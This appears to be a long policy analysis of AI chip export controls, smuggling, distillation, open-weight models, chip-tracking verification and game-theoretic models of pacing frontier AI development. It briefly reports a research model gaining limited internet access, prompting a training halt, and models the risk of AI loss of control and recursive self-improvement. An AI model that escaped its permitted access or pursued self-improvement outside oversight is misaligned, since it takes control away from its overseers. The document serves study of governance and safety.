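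The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about a tenth of China's capacity for training models. Epoch AI compiled a database of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of what China had legally imported or made. After adjusting for exaggerated claims and unreported cases, Epoch AI arrived at a range that overlapped substantially with that of a separate estimate based on the number of sellers and the size of their deals.

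According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a smuggler has good reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian customs but little reason to hide it from Chinese customs. Such gaps can also arise when goods pass through several ports, so the $3.2 billion difference is suggestive evidence of smuggling at best.

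Individual cases account for very few of the restricted chips that have reached China. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, traced 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million to Chinese universities and research institutes. It also traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. At the universities' price of roughly $30,000 a chip, the two together would come to about 500 chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the analysis firm's finding that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million of them.

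Renting chips through the cloud is legal and potentially larger in scale than smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that customers could rent about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025. Nobody knows how many of those served Chinese companies. Renting can also be hard to distinguish from smuggling. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says that some of the chips may have ended up in China.

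The November rule already seems to have affected the rental trade. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled within about two weeks. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train their models at home and run them abroad.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, counting legal, smuggled, domestic and rented chips. That would be about 14 per cent of the 20 million it gives as the world total. Controls have probably helped keep that share low, although American companies would have bought many chips anyway.

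Several Chinese companies can still train strong models at the same time, even though the controls have held down China's total number of chips. If training a leading model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents, China's 2.8 million could in principle support 28 such projects, though most of those chips are used to serve customers. The controls have limited how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run more than they have limited which companies can make one.

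### Distillation

A developer short of chips can save on training by learning from another developer's model. In distillation, it sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Ten million worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each, a token being a word or part of one, would total 50 billion tokens and cost $500,000 at $10 per million tokens. The stronger model's developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars getting it to produce such answers.

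OpenAI and other American developers have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models without permission. Developers commonly distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the practice is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors.

It is harder to tell how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. Their American rivals have an interest in blaming copying, while the companies have an interest in playing it down. DeepSeek has published original methods that developers elsewhere adopted, which suggests that Chinese companies do more than copy, but a company can do original work and still save a great deal by distilling.

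Chip controls do little to prevent distillation, because questions and answers travel over the internet. Companies can look for accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, and they can hide a model's reasoning. But a distiller can switch to whichever strong model has the laxest checks, so protection depends heavily on the least careful company selling access. A model that a company uses only internally is much safer from distillation, because outsiders cannot question it.

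### How controls weaken with time

The quantity of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same from one year to the next. The amount of computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling, because researchers find more efficient methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured this for language models built between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months means dividing by about 2.8 each year, or roughly three. If training a dangerous agent costs C0 today, its cost after t years is then

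C(t) = C0 ÷ 3^t

even if chips never get cheaper.

Suppose the agent costs $1 billion to train today and five actors can afford it. Suppose also that the number who can afford a project rises in proportion as its price falls, so that fifty actors could pay $100 million and 500 could pay $10 million. If each capable actor has a 1 per cent chance of releasing the agent in a given year, the outlook changes quickly:

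| Years from now | Cost of training | Actors able to pay | Chance of a year with no release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 5 | 95% |
| 1 | $333 million | 15 | 86% |
| 2 | $111 million | 45 | 64% |
| 3 | $37 million | 135 | 26% |
| 4 | $12 million | 405 | 2% |

The table shows only the effect of more actors being able to afford to train an agent, with each actor no more reckless than before. It probably overstates the danger, because many organisations with $12 million to spend have no AI researchers and do not want to train one.

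Controls that raise an actor's costs can delay this but not stop it. If a smuggler's markup doubles the price of compute, the buyer has to wait one halving, or eight months, for the project to cost what it would have cost without the markup. Each further doubling of the price adds eight months, so a tenfold increase delays the buyer by about 27 months.

Thresholds also go out of date. For the November rule's limit to keep restricting the same capability, BIS would have to cut it by about two-thirds every year. A limit of 760 H100s would fall to about 250 after one year and nine after four. Nine H100s is little more than a single server, so inspectors would have to watch a huge number of ordinary businesses.

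The eight-month figure may be wrong for small developers, the actors who matter here. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that much of the measured gain appears only in very large training runs, so small developers may benefit far less. But the measurements stop in 2023 and leave out newer methods of training models to reason. Small developers can also skip the training and download somebody else's model.

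### Open weights, a few months behind

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three or four months on general measures of ability. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts June's best open-weight model 3.4 months behind on a different index. The widest gap it records is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024.

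In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that the best open-weight model for hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found it four to seven months behind. AISI's tests of models from early and mid-2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the October figure does not mean the gap has started to widen again.

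The measured lag also depends on whether developers have seen the questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open-weight models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to what a model can do in a new situation. All such estimates compare open models with closed models that outsiders can test, so they leave out any stronger ones that companies keep to themselves.

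Still, if a leading company builds a dangerous agent and decides not to release it, someone else may publish an equally capable model less than a year later. Unless the developers of open-weight models also hold back, the company's restraint may delay the release of such an agent by only a matter of months.

Developers cannot take back published weights because the weights are a file of numbers that others can keep. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. That fits on a cheap disk and takes little more than an hour to download over a fast home connection. The downloaded model runs without contacting its maker, who cannot switch it off or force users to install a safer version. *Beyond the Binary* adds that users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards at small cost, and that they sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting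 the model for something harmless.

Chip controls are also much less useful after publication, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. A common rule of thumb puts training at 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses at each step and D is the number of tokens it learns from. Producing one token takes about 2 × N. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

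- training takes 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations
- producing one token takes 2 × 10^11 operations

An agent that writes 50 tokens a second all year produces about 1.6 billion tokens, which takes about 3.2 × 10^20 operations. The computing used for training could therefore run about 38,000 such agents for a year. Real agents also read a great deal, so the true number is lower, but running one agent still takes only a tiny fraction of the computing the developer needed to train the model.

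The trillion-parameter model would fit in the memory of one server with eight H100s, and smaller models need less. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card performed as well as the best models had a year or less before. A limit of 760 chips per data centre could not restrict people who run a downloaded model on such hardware, including anyone who uses one with OpenClaw.

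### A head start for defenders

Some people think the lag is useful. If the most capable models stay closed for a few months, defenders can use them to prepare before attackers get anything comparable.

In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than earlier ones. It kept the model from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their software. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

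An open-weight model that trails by only six or seven months would reach the level of April's Mythos Preview in October or November. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that restricting a single company's model no longer achieved much. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, had just warned that AI was speeding up attacks. Uren took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought they could keep such abilities from malicious users.

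A software fix protects only the machines whose owners install it. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a program with a serious flaw, and every two months half of those still exposed install the update. About 350 are still exposed after three months, and about 90 after seven. The extra four months protect about 260 hospitals, but attackers can still target the remaining 90, which are likely to be those with the fewest technical staff.

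Fixing a flaw can even help attackers. Programmers often publish a correction to open-source code before the update reaches users, and a skilled reader can work backwards from the correction to the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned unshipped fixes for the Firefox web browser into attacks that worked with a single click, against six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to deliver updates faster as well as find more flaws.

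Defence has its own weak links, though most attacks are not strictly weakest-link problems. A hospital that updates its software is safer even if its neighbour does not, unless the attack spreads by itself between them. The exposed hospitals also want protection but lack the staff to arrange it, much like the countries that could not eliminate smallpox alone. Governments and large software companies could pay for help. This would not work for every danger, because the human body cannot be updated against a new virus the way software can be updated against an attack.

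### Why developers publish weights

Withholding weights also has disadvantages. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes very large savings once an open-weight model can do a task that previously needed a closed one. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an outside company, and a researcher can examine and change the weights. A country without a leading AI company can avoid depending on a foreign one, which is one reason for France's interest in the open-weight developer Mistral.

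The size of these benefits is uncertain. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of open-weight models and relied on related work, including an estimate that open-source software may add about 2.2 per cent to national incomes in the long run. Open-source software has had decades to spread, so this estimate is weak evidence about the benefits of models that companies began publishing a few years ago. Growth in use is easier to see, as GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before.

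Defenders need open weights too. Anthropic chose the organisations that got Mythos through Project Glasswing, but a small company that was not chosen can download GLM-5.3 and test its own software without telling anyone what it finds. If developers stopped publishing weights, some criminals would still steal or rent strong models, while many honest users would go without. This argument for publishing weights holds as long as attackers and defenders benefit about equally, but it fails for a model that could do worldwide damage from one copy, because the number of honest users would make no difference.

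*Beyond the Binary* proposes a compromise in which developers publish a model only after tests show that its risks are manageable, with stricter tests for more capable models. This would keep most of the benefits of open weights, but it requires every capable developer to apply similar standards, and in 2025 they did not. Anthropic warned that its Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and kept it on its own servers. DeepSeek let anyone download its updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on overall benchmarks that summer. R1 may still have been less dangerous, since overall benchmarks do not measure skill with weapons, but there was no common test to compare the two models' risks.

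### Tracking chips and checking their work

Governments could enforce chip controls better if they knew where the chips were. A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to have a way to detect whether chips have been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by the companies, and electronic signals from the chips.

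The electronic method relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so for a round trip of t milliseconds the chip can be at most

d = 100 × t kilometres

away. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres off, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. To cheat, the smuggler would have to extract the key and leave a device in Singapore to answer in the chip's place.

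The method also has simpler weaknesses. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet, and then officials know it is missing but not where it went. Most of the millions of chips already sold may never report their location, although a software update could add the feature to some of them.

People in the industry disagree publicly about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that of course they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. The physics is simple and signed replies are routine in computing, so the remaining difficulties are probably protecting the keys and paying for the system.

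In late November, negotiators were still discussing whether to include the bill in the annual defence act. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version passed by a House committee gives the government a year after enactment to impose the requirement. At the rate in the earlier example, the computing needed for a given capability would fall by about two-thirds in that time. Rehman also objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which need not be random, so a dishonest owner could borrow chips for the day of the visit. Nuclear inspectors have long used short-notice visits to make this kind of deception harder.

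Inspectors who know where a chip is still cannot tell what it is doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what a chip has been training. Each chip would periodically save a short fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors could later pick a chip, ask the developer for the training data and the weights stored when a fingerprint was saved, and rerun a small part of the training. If the result did not match the fingerprint, the developer had lied about what it was training. The developer would have to let inspectors use its secret data and weights, perhaps inside a building that both sides guard, and the chips would need new protected features.

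Such a system is much further from use than location checks. It would work best for training runs that occupy thousands of chips for months, because inspectors could sample a few chips and still have a good chance of catching a violation. They would probably never check a single server running a published agent.

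## Pacing frontier AI in 2026: restraint among a few rivals

Only a few companies have enough chips to train the most capable AI models, and in 2026 the leaders of several of them said that all the companies should slow down. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety research and institutions have time to catch up. It differs from holding back a finished agent, but it delays the point at which a company has a dangerous agent that it could release or a thief could copy.

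### What companies and governments proposed

Employees of AI companies moved first. On 28 July, more than 1,100 of them published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for slowing AI development. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,386 by September.

That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he outlined legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test them and accept evaluators inside the company. It would also let the government block risky training. A developer with a much stronger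 new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

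On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested defining the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures four days later, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Two companies could therefore stay within the same limit even if one had a far more capable model.

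*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the only scheme that rival companies have signed together, the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that they accepted four layers of oversight, including audits and scrutiny by company boards, and that the White House was considering making the terms binding. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they face no penalty for missing the deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that control standards and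 board reviews are to follow in January.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China, in its account, called for AI to stay under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). After an earlier summit in September, the United States had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

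| Attempt | Who must comply | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | Nobody | Nobody |
| Amodei's November plan | Frontier developers, if it becomes law | Outside testers, resident evaluators and the government |
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI, by its own choice | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Nobody until companies agree | Nobody yet |
| White House Accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | Company teams, boards and auditors the companies hire |
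| Trump–Xi talks | Nobody so far | Nobody |

The Chinese developers that publish the strongest open-weight models did not sign the accord. Even if all six signatories keep their word, one of those developers could publish a model that matches what the signatories had a few months earlier.

### The charge of protecting incumbents

Fudenberg and Koh note that critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

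The charge has some force because safety rules often cost about the same for companies of every size. An audit that costs $5 million a year is trivial for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but it would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million. Governments could exempt small developers, but training gets cheaper so quickly that an exempt start-up might be able to build a model as capable as today's frontier models within a few years.

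Like chip controls, rules that kept newcomers out would make restraint easier to sustain, because each company would have fewer rivals to trust. Keeping newcomers out can make the world safer and also make established companies richer, so their support for such a rule doesn't show which effect they want.

The companies' public support for pacing does not show whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because a company would want everyone to slow down in either game.

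### When separate risks add up

The computer scientist Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, works out which game two players face when each can start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better AI, which builds a better one still. A player gains 1 by starting the process and nothing if only the other starts it. Each launch does expected damage r, which both players suffer equally. The outcome depends on r and on whether a second launch adds to the damage:

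| Damage r | The two launches' damage adds up | One launch does all the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both launch and gain | Both launch and gain |
| 3/4 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both launch and gain |
| 3/2 | Both hold back | Assurance game |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that launches gains 1 and adds only 3/4 to its own damage, so it launches whatever the other does. Each then suffers 3/2 in damage and ends up with −1/2, when each would have had 0 if neither had launched. In the assurance game, a lone launcher gets −1/2, so neither player wants to go first. But once one has launched, the other suffers the full damage either way, so it is better off launching too and gaining 1.

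The assurance game therefore arises in the strictest weakest-link case, where a single launch does all the harm. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two columns. If a second launch added half as much damage as the first, his payoffs would still give an assurance game at r = 3/2. Above r = 2, each player would hold back whatever the other did.

Competition can bring the prisoner's dilemma back. Suppose a player also loses 1/2 in business when a rival launches. If r = 3/4 and a single launch does all the damage, each player again does better by launching, whatever the other does, so both launch and get −1/4. The earlier release game became a prisoner's dilemma in the same way when the reward for releasing alone grew.

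Conitzer compares the assurance game to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but neither would light one if living there alone. Each may still light one if the other is going to anyway. He suggests that people who have lit tiny candles for years without a fire could, out of habit, keep lighting candles when the shops have only large ones. Harmless releases of weak agents such as OpenClaw could create the same kind of habit.

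Changing course would require the players to agree on when a launch is safe. At an event run by FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for starting recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to ensuring the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the members were imagining very different outcomes. The weakest-link groups in Vienna did badly even with much less uncertainty about where the danger began.

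### A race that the leader can stop

Fudenberg and Koh treat pacing as a decision that companies make continuously. Each of two firms chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the capability frontier is

A = max(A1, A2)

where A1 and A2 are the two firms' capabilities. A maximum over capabilities is a minimum over restraint. Measure each firm's restraint by how far it stays below some fixed level of capability, say 10. If the firms are at 6 and 8, their restraint is 4 and 2, and the frontier of 8 corresponds to the smaller figure. The firm at 6 could stop work entirely without lowering the frontier, just as raising a tall stretch of dyke does nothing for the island.

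A safety threshold, X, represents the state of safety research and institutions and rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. Disaster is impossible while the frontier, A, is at or below X. Above X, the risk generally grows with the gap, A − X, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If g is 0.5 and both firms start at the threshold and race for a year, the frontier rises by 1 and the threshold by 0.5. A year's pause would then close the 0.5 gap, but the firms would remain at risk during that year because they would still have the models they had built.

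A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, a year of racing multiplies the firm's profits by about 1.35 when its rival stands still and by about 1.11 when its rival races too.

Slowing from full speed to the speed of the threshold costs a firm (1 − g)α in profit growth if it slows alone. If its rival slows as well, the cost is only (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival takes less business from it. Fudenberg and Koh compare these amounts with the "effective hazard", the constant level of risk that would make racing exactly as profitable as it is under the actual, changing risk. With g at 0.5, the two amounts are 0.05 and 0.15. As yearly chances of disaster, they come to about 5 and 14 per cent:

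| Effective hazard | Yearly chance of disaster in the example | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Under 5% | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two | 5% to 14% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Over 14% | Pacing, but not a race in which both always go flat out |

In this example, firms that face a 4 per cent chance of disaster every year race anyway, because they count only their own lost profits. They would be more willing to slow down if they also counted the harm to everyone else. A law that made them pay for that harm could have the same effect, at least for disasters that left them able to pay.

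In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. The follower races until it draws level, and the leader has to decide whether to wait. Waiting is worthwhile if the leader expects both firms to pace afterwards. If it expects the rival to keep racing, waiting means giving up its lead for a short period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing such a rival earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it waits and 0.3448 if it races at once, so it races even though the difference is only 1.5 per cent.

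Pacing also has to start early enough. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the leader would have to pause for so long, and at so much risk, that it would prefer to keep racing.

Faster safety research makes pacing possible at lower levels of risk. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs in the example, to 0.025 and 0.075, because a firm that keeps pace with a faster threshold gives up less growth. If risk rises steadily with the gap, however, mistrust can still sustain a race even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms.

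These results depend on two firms that agree about the risk and can see each other's progress. A third firm that thinks the danger is negligible would race, and once it took the lead, the frontier would advance at that firm's pace.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies often use new models internally before customers get them. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay as a lag, L, between the time a firm develops a capability and the time its rival sees it. For that long, a firm can race at speed 1 while appearing to keep to speed g, and it builds a secret lead of

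(1 − g) × L

If g is 0.5 and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of racing. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but it never catches up because both firms have the same top speed.

Their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive. In the example above, with constant risk above the threshold and firms discounting future profits at 15 per cent a year, pacing can survive a lag of almost six years if the hazard is 0.10. The limit falls to about a year at 0.06 and about ten weeks at 0.052, just above the lower cutoff. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

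Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from admitting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, to track models before deployment. This supports Amodei's proposal to station evaluators inside companies. But the evaluators have to tell rivals enough to reassure them. Evaluators who report only to the company that hired them may improve its safety without giving other companies a reason to slow down.

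### Why two models disagree about deterrence

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that the prospect of a larger disaster makes rivals more careful, and that selfish states may choose a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all cognitive work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), however, finds that the size of the disaster does not affect when players deploy.

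Roussel and colleagues have two states choose between racing and pausing. A state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, while one that wins after pausing has none. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster costs both states C. Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and σ (sigma), which sets how uncertain the contest is, equals 0.2. A state that races against a pausing rival then wins about 68 per cent of the time. If C is 1.5, one state's expected payoffs are:

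| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Race | 0.42 | 0.20 |

This is another assurance game, and by their formulas it remains one while C is between about 0.76 and 2.17. Below that range both states race, and above it each pauses even if the other races. If σ falls to 0.1, so that the faster state wins more reliably, the limits of the range rise to about 1.6 and 8.9. Confidence about who would win can therefore make a moratorium much harder to reach.

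In Tan's model, the first player to deploy takes the prize. Suppose the AI is worth 20 if it works safely, deploying it costs 8, there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and a disaster costs each player 100. The leader and the follower can expect:

- leader: 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 8 = −12
- follower: 0 − 0.2 × 100 = −20

Deploying first loses money but loses less than following. If the disaster cost 1,000, deploying first would yield −192 and following −200. The gap would still be 8 because the disaster costs both players the same. Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It runs from 10 to 35 in this example and from 10 to 260 with the larger disaster.

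The three models disagree because they make different assumptions about whether holding back makes a disaster less likely. Shared harm does not explain the disagreement, since all three let a disaster hurt both sides. In Tan's comparison, a player that waits while its rival deploys faces the same 20 per cent risk. In the models by Roussel and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh, a pause can lower the risk. If waiting cut Tan's risk from 20 to 10 per cent, the follower would expect to lose only 10 by waiting, which would be better than deploying. In the version where the disaster costs 1,000, waiting would be better by 92.

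Tan's assumption suits the last stage of a race, when a rival will deploy regardless of what others do. He contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which players decide before the race begins and a large enough danger can support cooperation. Roussel and colleagues' assumption is more plausible at that earlier stage, because a pause could buy time for safety research. However, they go too far in assuming that a pause removes all the risk. They also assume the race ends when one state wins, though they acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence.

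Roussel and colleagues think states are becoming more willing to pause, and cite open letters, new government institutes and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. This is evidence of growing concern about C. But governments weigh C against the value of winning, which they may also be revising upwards.

Fear of disaster can even speed up a race. Suppose a player in Tan's example thinks its own AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing disaster and its rival's has a 30 per cent chance. Following now carries an expected loss of 30, so deploying first is better by 18 instead of 8. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk. Each has justified building advanced AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others, but at most one of them can be right that his own company is the safest.

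Tan proposes two solutions. The first is for the players to share the prize, so that they lose less by coming second. In the example, the suicide region would disappear once the follower could count on about 42 per cent of the AI's value. The second is for a government to impose a liability on the deployer alone, which would not cancel out. Courts could not collect after an existential disaster, but Tan argues that the threat of liability could still deter a company that does not know in advance how bad a failure would be.

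### Races with people and with language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, which the two split if they were tied.

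A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted more caution at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no significant difference. A separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

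The payoffs may be one reason. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who made a single Unsafe choice would win the whole prize. Even if the maximum risk of a setback was 90 per cent, one Unsafe choice in nine would carry only a 10 per cent risk, so that player would average about 99 points. Each Unsafe choice could pay off, but if both players always chose Unsafe, they would average only about 7 points each.

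Among players who were level and had last played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next rose by more than 80 per cent if an opponent had just chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so other researchers need to confirm them. If these patterns hold, they weaken the case for letting a follower catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a racing follower does no harm until it reaches the frontier, but a real developer might catch up by neglecting safety.

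In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the results are evidence about competitive pressure but not about whether people would gamble with everyone's safety.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
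| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

These figures come from 60 records of play for each model and 340 for people. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but people differed from one another far more than copies of most models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

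Some of the models probably did not understand the race. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was tested in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the game only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent. Showing it the immediate consequences of each choice raised its Unsafe rate from 52 to 61 per cent, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Larger models may do better at these tasks. Still, a company that asked a language model whether to match a rival's speed might get an answer that depended on which model it used and how it described the situation.

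### Proving restraint to a rival

If the rivals are in an assurance game, each needs evidence that the others are holding back. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A company that promises to slow down, or not to release an agent, faces much the same difficulty, because its rivals know that it might gain by breaking its promise.

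Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signal by when the sender pays. Applied to AI companies, they might look like this:

| Signal | When the company pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | A large enough lead may be worth the lost reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | An expensive pause | A company that means to cheat may pay too |
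| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A yearly fee for outside evaluators | A company that means to cheat may pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back by keeping its promise | A deposit held by a third party | The deposit must exceed the gain from cheating |

By this reasoning, OpenAI's eleven-day halt does little to show that the company will hold back next time. A company that planned to race later might also accept a delay to avoid regulation or win trust. The White House Accord is closer to tying hands, since a signatory that breaks its public promise risks its reputation. But that is the only penalty, and it may not be enough to deter a signatory from breaking its promise.

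A deposit changes the incentives in the same way as the penalty in the release game with the larger prize. In that game, a developer gained 5 by releasing alone, so if it had only a 50 per cent chance of losing its deposit, the deposit would have to exceed 10 to deter it. Few companies could afford a deposit large enough to offset a lead worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Better monitoring would be cheaper, because a smaller deposit can deter a developer that is more likely to lose it.

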